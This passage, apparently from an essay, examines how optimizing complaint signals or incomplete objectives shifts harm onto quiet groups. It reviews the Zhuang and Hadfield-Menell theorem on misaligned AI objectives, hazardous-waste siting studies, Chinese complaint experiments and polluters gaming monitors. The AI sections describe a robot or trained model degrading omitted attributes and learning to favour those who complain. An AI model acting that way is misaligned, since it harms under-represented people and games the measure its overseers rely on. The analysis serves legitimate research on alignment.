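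Showing people the harm their choices cause seems to help. In *Expressive voting versus information avoidance*, an experiment on choices that affect the climate, participants made fewer selfish choices when they could see the harm to others from the start, whether they were deciding alone or voting. A rater who sees only a well-written dismissal letter can't see the harm in this way, because nothing on the screen describes the employee who will receive it.

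### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about what happens to attributes that an objective leaves out. They imagine a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose objective covers only J of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

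They first show that if the robot's optimization settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without reducing its score, and use the freed resources to raise one that counts toward the score. The score would then go up, so the robot hadn't finished optimizing.

The gains might still be worth the losses, but the main theorem gives conditions under which they are not. Suppose a person has utility U(s) in a state of the world s, and resource limits restrict the possible states to those with C(s) ≤ 0. The theorem requires that, for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. If this holds, and an omitted attribute can fall far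 enough, then optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any given level. Without compactness, this is not guaranteed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can't sum to more than 100. The best possible result is therefore 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that optimizes only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, utility rose at first and then fell sharply, whichever two attributes they put in the objective.

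The paper is about one person's values and leaves combining several people's preferences to future work. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that the attributes could also be the well-being of different people. An omitted attribute is then like a person nobody represents when others divide the resources. In the truck example, if B's reporting rate is zero, B is in that person's position, and the software sends all 12 trucks to B.

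How much this proves about real systems depends on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that the robot can vary each attribute separately, limited only by resources. That would be false if the only road into the city ran through both districts, because every truck would wake people in both and no routing could favor A. The model also assumes that the robot optimizes to the limit, and it doesn't specify how long that would take.

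Neth adds that the theorem shows only that things would go badly if the omitted attributes could fall far enough, and perhaps they can't. In Neth's example, the two values are happiness and beauty, and optimizing happiness alone leaves no beauty and a total of about 4.25. This is a loss for a world that started with 3 of each, but a small gain for one that started with 2 of each. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get. Truck noise is such a case, because a household can't lose more than a whole night's sleep.

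Neth therefore proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible state in which it reaches the minimum is worse than the present. When both are true, optimizing fully makes things worse. An even split of trucks meets the condition if harm grows with the square of the burden, since total harm is 72 now and would be 144 if B had all the trucks.

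In the simpler version, where each truck does one unit of harm, the condition fails. Total harm is 12 however the city divides the trucks, so sending them all to B does not increase it. A theorem about total value can therefore leave out the unfairness, unless the measure of value includes fairness, which Neth's framework allows.

### Their remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to stop the robot from changing anything its objective omits, so that any gain by its own measure is a real gain. In the truck example, B would stay at six trucks, and the software could reduce complaints only by finding somewhere harmless to send the trucks from A. But the city would have to know how much harm B was suffering in order to keep it constant.

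The other remedy is to keep revising the objective. If the robot might destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If it never makes such wasteful trades, a person can give it the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use, let it improve them slightly, and then choose again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves matters as long as the robot moves slowly enough between revisions. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome if the person chooses the attributes that matter most and least each time.

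Neth objects that these remedies require people to measure what they left out because they couldn't measure it. A more modest alternative is to stop whenever life seems to be getting worse, but that works only if somebody notices. In the truck example, officials who check the number of complaints each month would see it fall from 21.6 to 12, and would have no reason to stop unless they had another source of information about B.

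### When a group counts for too little

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers attributes missing from the objective. Most quiet groups complain sometimes, so the objective underweights them rather than omitting them. The table shows what happens as B's reporting rate falls while A's stays at 0.5.

| B's reporting rate | Trucks in B | Complaints | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 36 | 72 |
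| 0.25 | 8 | 24 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12 | 104 |
| 0.01 | 11.8 | 1.4 | 138 |
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 144 |

A few complaints from B give it some protection, because their number rises with the burden. But a district that reports a tenth of its harm is spared only two of the 12 trucks.

The difference between a low complaint rate and a rate of zero matters more when the city can also remove trucks. If the software counts removing a truck as equal to one complaint, it removes six of the 12 when B's rate is 0.1. It removes none when B's rate is zero, because sending a truck to B adds no complaints. A silent district can therefore miss out on a low-penalty solution that would have helped everyone. Underweighting is also easier to correct than silence. The city could multiply B's complaints by five if it knew the true rates, but no multiplier can help a district that never complains.

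*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that include everything people care about but give some of it the wrong weight. It proves that optimizing such an objective leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nothing can improve without something else getting worse, but that it can lead to the worst point on that frontier. Reaching the frontier doesn't protect B, because if the city can't remove trucks, every way of dividing them is on the frontier, including sending them all to B.

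Cross and colleagues proved that harmful weights exist but acknowledge that this doesn't show how likely training is to produce them. With complaint signals, there is less doubt about which groups will get less weight. A group's weight is its reporting rate, so the people who complain least always get the least weight.

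## Where hazardous-waste facilities were built

A company that wants to build a hazardous-waste plant faces much the same choice as the routing software. Whoever lives next to the plant will bear most of the smell, traffic and risk, and some neighbors will give the company far more trouble than others. They may turn out in large numbers at a hearing, demand compensation, or hire a lawyer who can delay the permit for years. Managers looking for the cheapest site will consider that trouble along with the price of land. A firm can therefore optimize for low opposition even if nobody there counts complaints, and so can a permit agency whose officials want to avoid a fight.

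The United States has decades of records on where hazardous-waste facilities opened and who lived nearby, so researchers can check whether the facilities were built near people who could not object. They have disagreed about the answer since the 1980s.

The case that started the argument shows why a site with little opposition can be a bad place for a landfill. *Environmental Justice*, a review of the economics by Banzhaf, Ma and Timmins, recounts that in 1978 someone working for the Ward Transformer Company illegally dumped 31,000 gallons of PCBs, a toxic industrial chemical, along 210 miles of North Carolina roads. The state needed a landfill for the contaminated soil and found two possible sites. The Chatham County site was on public land, so residents could take part in the decision. The Warren County site was on private land that a lender had recently foreclosed on, and residents had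 no such right. Warren County was 59.5 percent Black, compared with 26.9 percent in Chatham, and about a quarter of Warren's families were poor. The Warren site was also worse on scientific grounds, because the water table was shallow and people nearby drank from private wells.

The state chose Warren County. Residents began protesting in 1982 and drew national attention, but the landfill stayed. Evidence of a leak emerged in 1993, and workers later dug up and burned 81,500 tons of soil at a cost of $18 million.

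People can also object loudly and have little effect on a decision. In 1988 a company proposed a toxic-waste incinerator near Kettleman City, California, where 90 percent of residents were Hispanic and 40 percent spoke no English. Residents got inadequate notice, grudging translation, and meetings in places that were hard to reach. They protested vigorously, but Kings County initially approved the plan. The county expected the incinerator to bring in $7 million a year, which it could spend across its 1,400 square miles, while the pollution would have stayed near one town. The effective reporting rate was low because little of what residents said affected the decision.

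### Where companies chose to expand

Hamilton (1993), in *Politics and Social Costs*, argues that communities differ in how much their residents value a clean environment and in how well those residents can organize. The site with the least political opposition may therefore not be the site where a plant does the least harm.

To test whether companies respond to a community's ability to organize, Hamilton looked at where hazardous-waste firms planned to add capacity. Nobody can observe a protest that a company avoided by going somewhere else, so Hamilton used voter turnout as a stand-in for that ability. This is reasonable because voting, like protesting, takes a person's time for a benefit that everyone shares. Firms took the potential for collective action into account. They were more likely to expand in communities with lower turnout.

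In *Testing for environmental racism*, Hamilton (1995) used companies' plans for 1987 to 1992 to compare three explanations for why race and pollution are correlated. ZIP codes where companies planned to expand averaged 25 percent non-white residents, compared with 18 percent in areas without net expansion.

One explanation is that owners or politicians are prejudiced and put pollution near people they dislike, even if another site would be more profitable. Another is the Coasian view, in which companies prefer places where people ask for less compensation, usually because they are poorer. The third is that people in the chosen places mind the pollution as much as anyone but are less likely to organize against it, so the company can pay less compensation.

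Differences in the likelihood of collective action best explained the companies' choices. One would expect this result if firms were minimizing opposition instead of harm, and it is the closest match in this literature to the worry about complaint signals. But voter turnout also tends to rise with education and income, which affect how much people would pay for clean air, so it is hard to be sure that the statistics separated the likelihood of collective action from willingness to pay. The seven-percentage-point gap is also fairly modest.

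### Michigan before and after people objected

If companies choose sites where they expect the least opposition, they should have chosen differently before people began to object. Saha and Mohai tested this in Michigan in *Historical Context and Hazardous Waste Facility Siting* (2005).

By their account, most Americans before 1970 accepted pollution in exchange for prosperity. Local planning offices approved waste plants under the same rules as other factories, and the public rarely objected. Opposition to landfills and incinerators grew during the 1970s and became much stronger at the end of the decade because of Love Canal, a neighborhood near Niagara Falls built on buried chemical waste. Residents there campaigned until the federal government bought their homes.

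New laws also changed how people could object. The federal Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 and a Michigan law of 1979 moved the decision from local governments to a state agency. The agency could override local opposition and had to approve any proposal that met the legal and technical requirements. The public had 45 days to comment, but only after the agency had drafted the permit. Opponents could still delay a project with appeals and lawsuits until the company gave up and looked elsewhere. This took lawyers, technical experts and money, so it worked best for affluent communities.

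Those communities also organized first. Surveys of citizens' groups in the early 1980s found that their members were mainly white-collar and sometimes working-class. A coherent movement in communities of color emerged only in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Saha and Mohai therefore predicted no disparity before 1970, a disparity in the 1970s, and a larger one in the 1980s. They studied the 23 commercial hazardous-waste facilities operating in Michigan in 1989, using census data to estimate who lived within a mile of each one around the time it opened. They compared those people with everyone else in the same metropolitan areas and rural counties. This was a stricter test than comparing them with all of Michigan, where non-white people made up a smaller share of the population.

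The table uses the census at the start of each decade.

| Decade opened | Facilities | Non-white, within a mile | Non-white, farther away | Average family income within a mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 2 | under 1% | 12% | 11% higher than farther away |
| 1960s | 5 | about 1% | 14% | 4% lower |
| 1970s | 8 | 46% | 16% | 23% lower |
| 1980s | 8 | 53% | 22% | 38% lower |

Before 1970, companies opened hazardous-waste facilities in almost entirely white neighborhoods with normal incomes and healthy demand for housing. After 1970, they opened them in neighborhoods that were much poorer than their surroundings and had two to three times the share of non-white residents. The 46 percent figure dates from the 1970 census, before that decade's facilities arrived, so white residents moving away from those facilities can't explain it.

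The prediction about the 1980s was half right, since the economic disparity grew but the racial disparity did not. Homes near the 1970s sites had been worth 37 percent less than homes farther away, and the gap was 52 percent for the 1980s sites. Non-white residents were 2.9 times as common near the 1970s sites as elsewhere, and 2.4 times as common near the 1980s sites.

This is the closest the siting record comes to the experiment that would measure a cross-effect. Better-off white communities started objecting much more, poor and Black communities mostly hadn't yet, and new facilities began to appear in poor and Black neighborhoods. If the increase in objections caused the change in siting, the cross-effect was positive and companies were shifting harm.

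However, Detroit was also losing factories and white residents at the same time, which left cheap land in neighborhoods that were becoming poorer. Within a mile of the 1980s sites, 24 percent of the housing disappeared during that decade. A company that cared only about cheap industrial land might have picked the same sites. Saha and Mohai argue that this decline also made neighborhoods less able to resist. That seems plausible, but it means their data can't separate the effect of cheap land from the effect of weak resistance. A similar study of a state where opposition grew later would help.

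The result for the years before 1970 also depends on only seven facilities. Because the list includes only facilities that were operating in 1989, it would omit a plant that opened in a Black neighborhood in 1955 and closed in 1980. The percentages combine the residents of all the circles from a given decade, so a few crowded Detroit neighborhoods can outweigh several small towns. Five of the eight facilities from the 1980s were in the city of Detroit.

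No new commercial hazardous-waste facility opened in Michigan between 1989 and the time of the study. The study can't show why, but companies may build less when nearly every community is ready to object. Some of the groups fighting these facilities had also stopped arguing about where to put the waste and started asking industry to produce less of it.

### What the Cerrell report advised

The Michigan figures don't show what anybody intended. People usually cite the 1984 Cerrell report as evidence of intent. Saha and Mohai use it in their argument about hazardous waste, although the report was about plants that burn garbage for energy.

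Much of what campaigners say about the report is true. It was meant to help planners choose sites with "the least amount of political resistance", and it set out seven political criteria for finding them. The consultants thought the plants were clean and safe, and blamed much of the opposition on confusion with badly run landfills, so they saw themselves as helping planners avoid a pointless fight. But they also expected nearby homes to lose value while the wider community benefited.

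The well-known list of people "least likely to resist" is on an introductory page that campaigners added to the report. It includes people with low incomes, people with no more than a high-school education, Catholics, and people who have lived in the area for more than 20 years. Banzhaf and colleagues describe a similar profile. Neither version mentions race, though poverty rates and education levels differ by race in the United States.

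Energy Justice Network calls the report the "Master Plan" for siting, saying that almost every new group it or an allied organization has helped fits the profile. This is weak evidence, because those groups had sought help resisting a facility, and the profile described people who were expected not to resist.

The public didn't hear of the report until the *Los Angeles Times* broke the story about three years later. *Rachel's Hazardous Waste News*, an activist newsletter, argued that planners across the country were applying the report's ideas, because site after site was in an area that was poor, rural or both. It also noted that local people were successfully fighting plans for such sites.

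The report is more useful as evidence about timing. The consultants wrote that waste facilities had aroused little public concern before the environmental movement of the 1970s, which supports Saha and Mohai's history. The report also shows that planners in the early 1980s were willing to pay for a forecast of who would object. With such a forecast, a firm or agency didn't have to use trial and error to find places where residents were unlikely to object.

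### The national pattern

Michigan might be unusual. In *Which came first, people or pollution?*, Mohai and Saha (2015) did a similar nationwide study of 319 commercial hazardous-waste facilities that opened between 1966 and 1995. They divided the facilities into six groups by opening date and drew a circle of 3-kilometer radius around each facility.

Around the time the facilities opened, white people made up a smaller share of residents inside the circles than outside them in all six groups. The disparities were largest for facilities that opened around 1980, shortly after Love Canal, and smaller for those that opened around 1990. This fits the idea that the disparities grew when only some communities had learned to object.

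Growing opposition can't explain the disparities that already existed around the earliest facilities, which opened between 1966 and 1970, when opposition was supposedly rare. These disparities were greater for Hispanic residents than for Black residents. Saha and Mohai found nothing similar in Michigan, perhaps because few Hispanic people lived in the neighborhoods they studied.

Local studies also disagree on the timing. Saha and Mohai cite Andrew Hurley's 1997 study of 56 hazardous sites in St. Louis, where Black residents were overrepresented near sites dating from 1975 or later but not near older ones. In Chicago, by contrast, Brett Baden and Don Coursey found in 2002 that the most contaminated sites were disproportionately in poor neighborhoods in the 1960s but not in the 1990s.

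Mohai and Saha also checked whether race still predicted a nearby facility after accounting for property values, college degrees and occupations. They analyzed census tracts, which usually have 2,500 to 8,000 residents. In the table, "more likely" means that tracts with a larger share of a group were more likely to be near a new facility, other things being equal.

| Years opened | Facilities | Black residents | Hispanic residents | Asian and Pacific Islander residents |
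|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1970 | 26 | less likely | more likely | no estimate |
| 1971–1975 | 55 | less likely | no clear link | no estimate |
| 1976–1980 | 88 | more likely | more likely | more likely |
| 1981–1985 | 68 | more likely | more likely | no clear link |
| 1986–1990 | 58 | no clear link | more likely | more likely |
| 1991–1995 | 24 | no clear link | no clear link | more likely |

Mohai and Saha's results only partly support their claim that the racial disparities were independent of property values and other social characteristics for the whole 30 years. In the early 1970s, no group's share of the population predicted more facilities once they included the other factors, though at least one group's did in each of the other periods. A larger Black population raised the chance of a facility only from 1976 to 1985 and lowered it in the first ten years.

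Low property values predicted new facilities only from 1981 on, which counts against the simplest market explanation, that companies were only looking for cheap land. Tracts with many professionals and managers were less likely to get a facility in four of the six periods. Mohai and Saha take this as support for the opposition explanation, since such people have the skills and contacts to fight a permit. They may be right, but the study did not measure opposition, and professionals also tend to live away from industrial land for reasons unrelated to protest.

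### How the choice of map changes the answer

Two earlier national studies had found almost no racial disparity when facilities opened (Michael Oakes, Douglas Anderton and Andy Anderson, 1996; Vicki Been and Francis Gupta, 1997). In a 2015 review, also titled *Which came first, people or pollution?*, Mohai and Saha argue that the studies found so little disparity mainly because of how the researchers decided who counted as a neighbor.

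The earlier studies treated only the census tract containing a plant as exposed. If a plant stood on the eastern edge of its tract, across the road from a crowded Black neighborhood in the next tract, the families in that neighborhood would count as unexposed. A household five miles west of the plant, but in the same tract, would count as exposed. Any racial disparity in exposure would look smaller than it was, or even reversed.

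Nearly half of the country's commercial hazardous-waste facilities are within a quarter mile of a census tract boundary. The tracts that contain them range from 0.07 to 7,521 square miles, so people living in the same tract as a facility can be next door to it or an hour's drive away.

Mohai and Saha applied both methods to the same 319 facilities. They found racial disparities in every period when they used circles. When they used tracts, the disparities were much smaller and sometimes reversed, and only one racial result remained significant after they included the other factors. Since the facilities were the same, the contradiction must come from the method.

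Circles are better for studying who bears the harm, because smoke doesn't stop at a tract boundary. But the radius is somewhat arbitrary, and the method assumes that people are spread evenly across each tract. In the analysis of race and property values, one plant in a dense city could have dozens of tracts nearby, while a rural plant might have none. A few urban facilities may therefore have strongly influenced the results.

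The results also depend on the size of the areas compared. If each county has one polluted Black neighborhood and one clean white one, a comparison of counties will show no connection between race and pollution. Banzhaf and colleagues cite a survey of 110 studies, where most of the studies that found no connection had used larger areas. They add that large areas can also exaggerate a connection, depending on how people are distributed.

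Even exact data on who lives near each facility would not show how much it harms them. Facilities handle different amounts of waste, and beryllium in the air is more than 3 million times as hazardous as the same amount of some other chemicals that companies report. Counting plants would not reveal whether those near poor neighborhoods were unusually clean or unusually dirty.

### Evidence that race didn't decide it

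The earlier studies still deserve some weight. Been and Gupta found no significant evidence that a tract's share of African Americans affected its chance of getting a facility during the following decade. They found a link with the Hispanic share in 1970, but also found that poorer tracts were less likely to be chosen. Oakes and colleagues compared tracts that had facilities with other tracts where many people worked in industry, and found no sign that companies favored poor or minority areas when choosing sites.

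That comparison is sensible for studying how companies choose among industrial areas, but less useful for studying who bears the harm, because many American cities had already put industrial zones beside minority neighborhoods. A company that later chose any industrial site would repeat that pattern even if it never considered race or protest.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Texas. In *Effects of Socio-Economic and Input-Related Factors on Polluting Plants' Location Decisions*, Wolverton (2008) studied 361 factories that opened after 1975 and released enough toxic chemicals to appear in a federal register. For each factory, Wolverton compared the tract the company chose with 49 picked at random. The study included wages, property values, distance to a railroad, and other business costs that earlier work had often left out.

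When Wolverton matched all the state's registered plants to the 1990 census, tracts with more non-white residents were more likely to have one. Race no longer mattered when she matched the newer plants to the population around the time they opened. Tracts that got a plant between 1976 and 1985 were about 20 percent non-white, compared with 23 percent for other tracts. Companies still avoided richer areas, but also very poor ones.

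The comparison is imperfect because the 1990 figures include about 990 plants that opened before 1976. Wolverton also used tracts instead of circles, which may have hidden some disparities. But she used tracts in both parts of the study and found a racial pattern in one of them, so the use of tracts can't be the whole explanation.

Contrary to Hamilton's result, Wolverton found that factories were more likely to open in counties where more people voted. This is a problem for the opposition theory, though it may not refute it. County turnout doesn't show which neighborhoods within the county are well organized. Factories also bring jobs, so some of their neighbors may want them, whereas the Cerrell consultants admitted that garbage-burning plants provide few jobs. And in some versions of Wolverton's analysis, companies avoided tracts with many long-term residents, who have more reason to defend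 the neighborhood.

Existing factories were one of the best predictors of new ones. Tracts that got a factory between 1976 and 1985 already had an average of 2.5 older polluting plants, compared with 0.2 in other tracts. Companies may build near existing plants to share suppliers and workers, or because zoning leaves them little choice. Wolverton suggests that they may also take an existing plant as a sign that the neighbors won't object much. If so, the number of existing plants looks like a purely economic measure but partly reflects how little opposition companies expect. However, leaving this measure out of the analysis did not make race significant.

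### People who moved in later

Wolverton's findings raise the possibility that the plants came first and the disparity followed. A plant makes nearby homes cheaper, families who can afford to leave do so, and poorer families move in. Economists call this residential sorting, and it would produce the same pattern as discriminatory siting even if companies had chosen their sites at random.

The evidence on whether waste facilities change the neighborhoods around them is mixed. Been and Gupta found little sign that they do. Mohai and Saha found that white residents were leaving and Hispanic and Asian residents were arriving after facilities opened, but that these changes had often begun a decade or two earlier. They concluded that companies were choosing neighborhoods already in transition, where old social ties were weakening and local organizations may have been losing members.

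Studies that follow people provide more evidence of sorting than studies that follow neighborhoods. Jeremy Pais and colleagues tracked Black and white households from 1991 to 2007. Among households that moved often, white households tended to end up in less and less polluted areas and Black households in more polluted ones, even after the researchers accounted for differences in income and other circumstances. Banzhaf and colleagues warn that counts of who lives in a neighborhood can miss sorting, because very different patterns of movement can produce the same counts.

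From these studies, Banzhaf and colleagues conclude that companies did tend to open facilities where at least some minority groups were overrepresented. They note Wolverton's finding that land, labor and transportation seem to explain this better than race does. They think the idea that companies discriminate out of simple dislike is a distraction, and that few activists believe it.

Sorting and the search for low opposition can also reinforce each other. If the residents most able to fight a plant are also the most able to move, a manager who wants to expand after they leave will face less opposition than when the plant opened. The expansion plans Hamilton studied could partly reflect this.

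### Data centers

Americans are now objecting to data centers, a newer kind of facility. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict them, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers*. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

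The votes don't show what will happen to the blocked projects. Developers could cancel them, redesign them to use less water, or move them to places where fewer people object, which would shift the harm. A researcher could use Saha and Mohai's method to compare the neighbors of sites that developers chose before and after the votes. The comparison should include abandoned sites. The hazardous-waste studies mostly lack these, which is one reason they can't trace a particular plant from a town that refused it to a town that didn't.

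Moving a data center wouldn't shift all of its harms equally. Its current neighbors would escape the air pollution from its generators, but their electricity bills might be just as high if the new site drew power from the same grid.

### From facilities to trained systems

The siting record makes the general argument about complaint signals more believable, but only by analogy. Companies had a reason to avoid opposition, and communities differed in how much opposition they could mount. This could have produced disparities even if nobody disliked the people who ended up living near the facilities. The disparities were largest in the years when communities probably differed most in their ability to object.

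A trained model differs from a waste company in ways that could make the problem better or worse. Siting a plant always means choosing who bears the harm, but much of what a chatbot does involves no such choice. On the other hand, companies opened only 16 of the Michigan facilities in 20 years, and each decision was expensive and hard to reverse. A model can easily try many small variations and keep whatever brings fewer complaints, so it might pick up differences between groups that no site planner would notice. It would have to find them in its feedback or in what users tell it, while a planner could hire a consultant to look for such differences.

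The siting studies also had no record of complaints. Hamilton used voter turnout as a proxy for opposition, other researchers used race, income or occupation, and nearly all of them used distance from a facility as a proxy for harm. They could not rerun past decisions, such as those in Michigan in the 1970s, to see what would have happened if the suburbs had complained less. Developers of a trained system have the complaints, and they could double the weight of one group's feedback, retrain the model, and measure whether it treats everyone else worse.

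## Whether answering complaints moves pollution or reduces it

In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2024), Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues had volunteers complain about some polluting plants in China, then checked whether the others polluted more. This is close to the experiment that the siting researchers couldn't run.

### Three thousand complaints

China requires its largest industrial polluters to measure their emissions continuously. In 2020 the system covered 24,620 plants, which produced more than 75 percent of the country's industrial emissions. Regulators and the public can see the hourly readings online, yet about a third of the plants broke a limit in 2019.

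A complaint about one of these plants therefore gave officials no new facts about its emissions, only evidence that somebody minded. The experiment is unusually useful because it separates the effect of complaining from the effect of information.

The researchers randomly assigned about one plant in seven to a control group, about which volunteers filed no complaints, five in seven to a private group, and one in seven to a public group. From May to December 2020, the team checked each day for plants that had exceeded a limit the day before. For plants in the private group, a volunteer sent the regulator a direct message, used the official website or hotline, or phoned the plant. For those in the public group, a volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and tagged the local regulator. The wording was much the same in both groups. Graduate students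 who didn't know which group a plant was in removed false alarms, such as readings from idle plants. That left 5,366 violations, about which the volunteers filed 2,941 complaints.

Control plants broke a limit on about 0.94 percent of days. Private complaints reduced this rate by about 24 percent and public ones by about 62 percent. Public complaints also reduced the average concentration of sulfur dioxide in plants' smoke by 12.2 percent. In wastewater, they reduced chemical oxygen demand (COD), a standard measure of organic pollution, by 3.7 percent, though that estimate is less certain. Private complaints had no clear effect on either. The volume of gas and water leaving the plants didn't change, so total emissions fell along with the concentrations. Buntaine and colleagues found no increase in signs that plants had tampered with their monitors, such as missing hours or suspiciously low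 readings.

Regulators responded more when a complaint was more visible. For half the Weibo posts, the researchers paid a company to add about ten likes and shares. Regulators replied to roughly 16 percent of the ordinary posts and 22 percent of the promoted ones, and their replies to promoted posts were about twice as long. About 12 percent of promoted posts led to proof of an on-site inspection, compared with 7 percent of ordinary posts.

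Local officials had told Buntaine and colleagues that politicians press them to be lenient with important employers, but that a protest can end a career. The researchers conclude that public complaints made officials worry less about growth and more about unrest. Threatening to take a complaint to a higher level of government made no detectable difference.

Officials clearly neglected the control group. They had the readings and a legal duty to investigate, but violations continued more often at plants the volunteers didn't complain about. If a volunteer had posted about one of those plants, its neighbors would probably have had cleaner air without complaining themselves.

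### Whether the other plants got worse

Part of the 62 percent gap could come from pollution shifting to the control plants. The gap would appear if public complaints made the targeted plants cleaner, but also if inspectors rushed to those plants and let the control plants pollute more.

To tell these apart, the researchers varied the share of plants that could draw complaints. They put 95 percent of plants in the complaint groups in 60 percent of China's prefectures (administrative areas usually centered on a city), and 70 percent in the other prefectures. If complaints draw inspectors away from other plants, as with the noise inspectors in the imaginary city, control plants should pollute more in the 95 percent areas than in the 70 percent areas. This comparison is a version of the cross-effect, with plants in place of people.

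Buntaine and colleagues found no such increase. The violation rate at control plants was about 0.1 percentage points higher in the 95 percent areas, with a standard error of 0.2 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. Their sulfur dioxide was slightly lower and their COD slightly higher, but neither difference was significant. Plants in the complaint groups broke limits about 20 percent less often in the 95 percent areas than in the 70 percent areas. Public air-quality stations, which don't rely on the plants' equipment, also recorded about 3.5 percent less sulfur dioxide in the 95 percent areas. Both of these results are only weakly significant. The researchers conclude that other plants did not undo the reductions.

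That conclusion is probably right, but the control plants provide little support for it. Plants in the complaint groups broke limits about 0.3 points less often than control plants, on average. Suppose that gap was the same everywhere, and that inspectors had only moved their effort around, so that the total number of violations stayed the same. Raising the share of plants in the complaint groups from 70 to 95 percent would then have raised the control plants' violation rate by only about 0.07 points. The study could not have detected an increase that small, because its standard error was 0.2 points.

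The other two results are better evidence that answering complaints reduced pollution rather than moving it. Plants in the complaint groups did better in the 95 percent areas than in the other areas, and the air there was cleaner. If inspectors had only shifted their effort away from control plants, the complaint-group plants would have done slightly worse in the 95 percent areas, which had fewer control plants to take inspectors from, and the air would have been equally dirty in both kinds of area.

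However, the air result is larger than the direct effects can explain. Complaints reduced each plant's sulfur dioxide by about 6 percent on average, so extending them to another quarter of the plants should have reduced emissions from monitored plants by only about 1.4 percent. Either the complaints deterred violations more widely or chance inflated the estimate.

The experiment also put little strain on inspectors. The volunteers' complaints came to about one a month per prefecture, while other citizens filed 271,859 pollution complaints over the same period. An office can handle one more complaint a month without neglecting other work, but a large campaign might force it to choose which problems to address. The experiment's eight months were also too short for companies to move production to new sites. Kubinec and Reinstein (2023) published a review of the study, *Evaluation 1 of "Does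 the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?"*. The journal version, which appeared about seven months later, kept the finding on displacement.

Cleaning up was also unusually easy. The researchers joined a handful of inspections and saw that almost all the large plants already owned the equipment they needed to comply. Managers sometimes switched it off to save energy. The emissions data fit this account. After public complaints, plants spent more days below 40 percent of the limit, as one would expect if they had turned the equipment back on. If each further reduction were expensive, they might have clustered just below the limit instead. This corresponds to the case in the truck model where removing harm costs less than moving it.

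### Upstream and downstream of a monitor

In 2003 China's central government began to judge local leaders partly on readings from monitoring stations along major rivers. A station measures only the water that reaches it, so its readings can reflect pollution from a factory just upstream but not from one just downstream. Harm to people who live below the station therefore doesn't affect the readings on which an official's promotion depends, just as harm to people who never complain doesn't affect a score based on complaints.

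*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) compared factories upstream and downstream of 161 of these stations between 2000 and 2007. The government had chosen the locations mainly for hydrological reasons, before the readings mattered to anyone's career. Factories on the two sides had been similar before 2003. In a sample of 9,797 heavy polluters, those just upstream discharged 52 to 57 percent less COD than those just downstream.

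The upstream factories had cleaned up at considerable cost. They each had about one more wastewater treatment system than those downstream, used less fresh water and ran for about 200 fewer hours a year. In a separate sample of industrial firms, polluting firms upstream were at least 24 percent less productive than those downstream. This gap was concentrated within about five kilometers of a station, and it was small and uncertain where the city's top leader was too old for promotion. Upstream firms also paid higher discharge fees, although upstream factories discharged less.

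The gap in COD seems to reflect mainly neglect, with officials cleaning up one stretch of river and leaving the next one alone, rather than pollution moving downstream. He and colleagues found no sign that polluting firms avoided the upstream side during those years. To test whether rules on one side had affected productivity on the other, they also replaced the downstream firms in their comparison with similar ones far from any station, and found no significant spillover. In later data, however, firms did tend to avoid the upstream side. Large factories are slow and expensive to move, so neglect in the first few years may have turned into shifting as companies chose new sites.

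Chen, Kahn and colleagues, in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, found that uneven regulation along the Yangtze pushed polluting activity upstream, where it did more damage to people farther down the river. The rules also focused on chemical oxygen demand (COD), which gave officials little reason to spend money on reducing more harmful pollutants.

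### One day in six

Polluters can also change when they pollute. American counties that exceed federal limits on particles in the air face stricter permits for their factories and may lose highway money. Daily monitoring is expensive, so many stations sample the air only every six days, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements to compare pollution on days when monitors took samples with pollution on the five days between samples. From 2001 to 2013, particle pollution around 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7 percent when the county's average reading in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and disappeared when recent readings were far below it. There was no gap around stations that took samples every day.

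Polluters could have produced this pattern by postponing dirty work until the next unmonitored day, or by cutting back on monitored days without making up for it later. Zou used 490 station closures to find out which. After a station closed, pollution rose on the days it would have taken samples and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that the cleaner days hadn't made the other days dirtier.

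Harm did not move from one group to another here, because the same people breathe the air on all six days. Their air was slightly cleaner on one day, but the official record understated how dirty it usually was because that day was taken as typical of the rest.

Local governments seem to have helped. Many issue advisories on high-pollution days asking residents to drive less and save energy. Zou found that cities were about 10 percent more likely to issue one on a monitoring day. A single factory has little control over a county's reading, so some coordination of this kind is more plausible than thousands of polluters each following the monitoring schedule on their own.

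A simpler way to hide pollution is to turn off the monitor, which doesn't reduce pollution even briefly. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

### Pollution that crosses a state line

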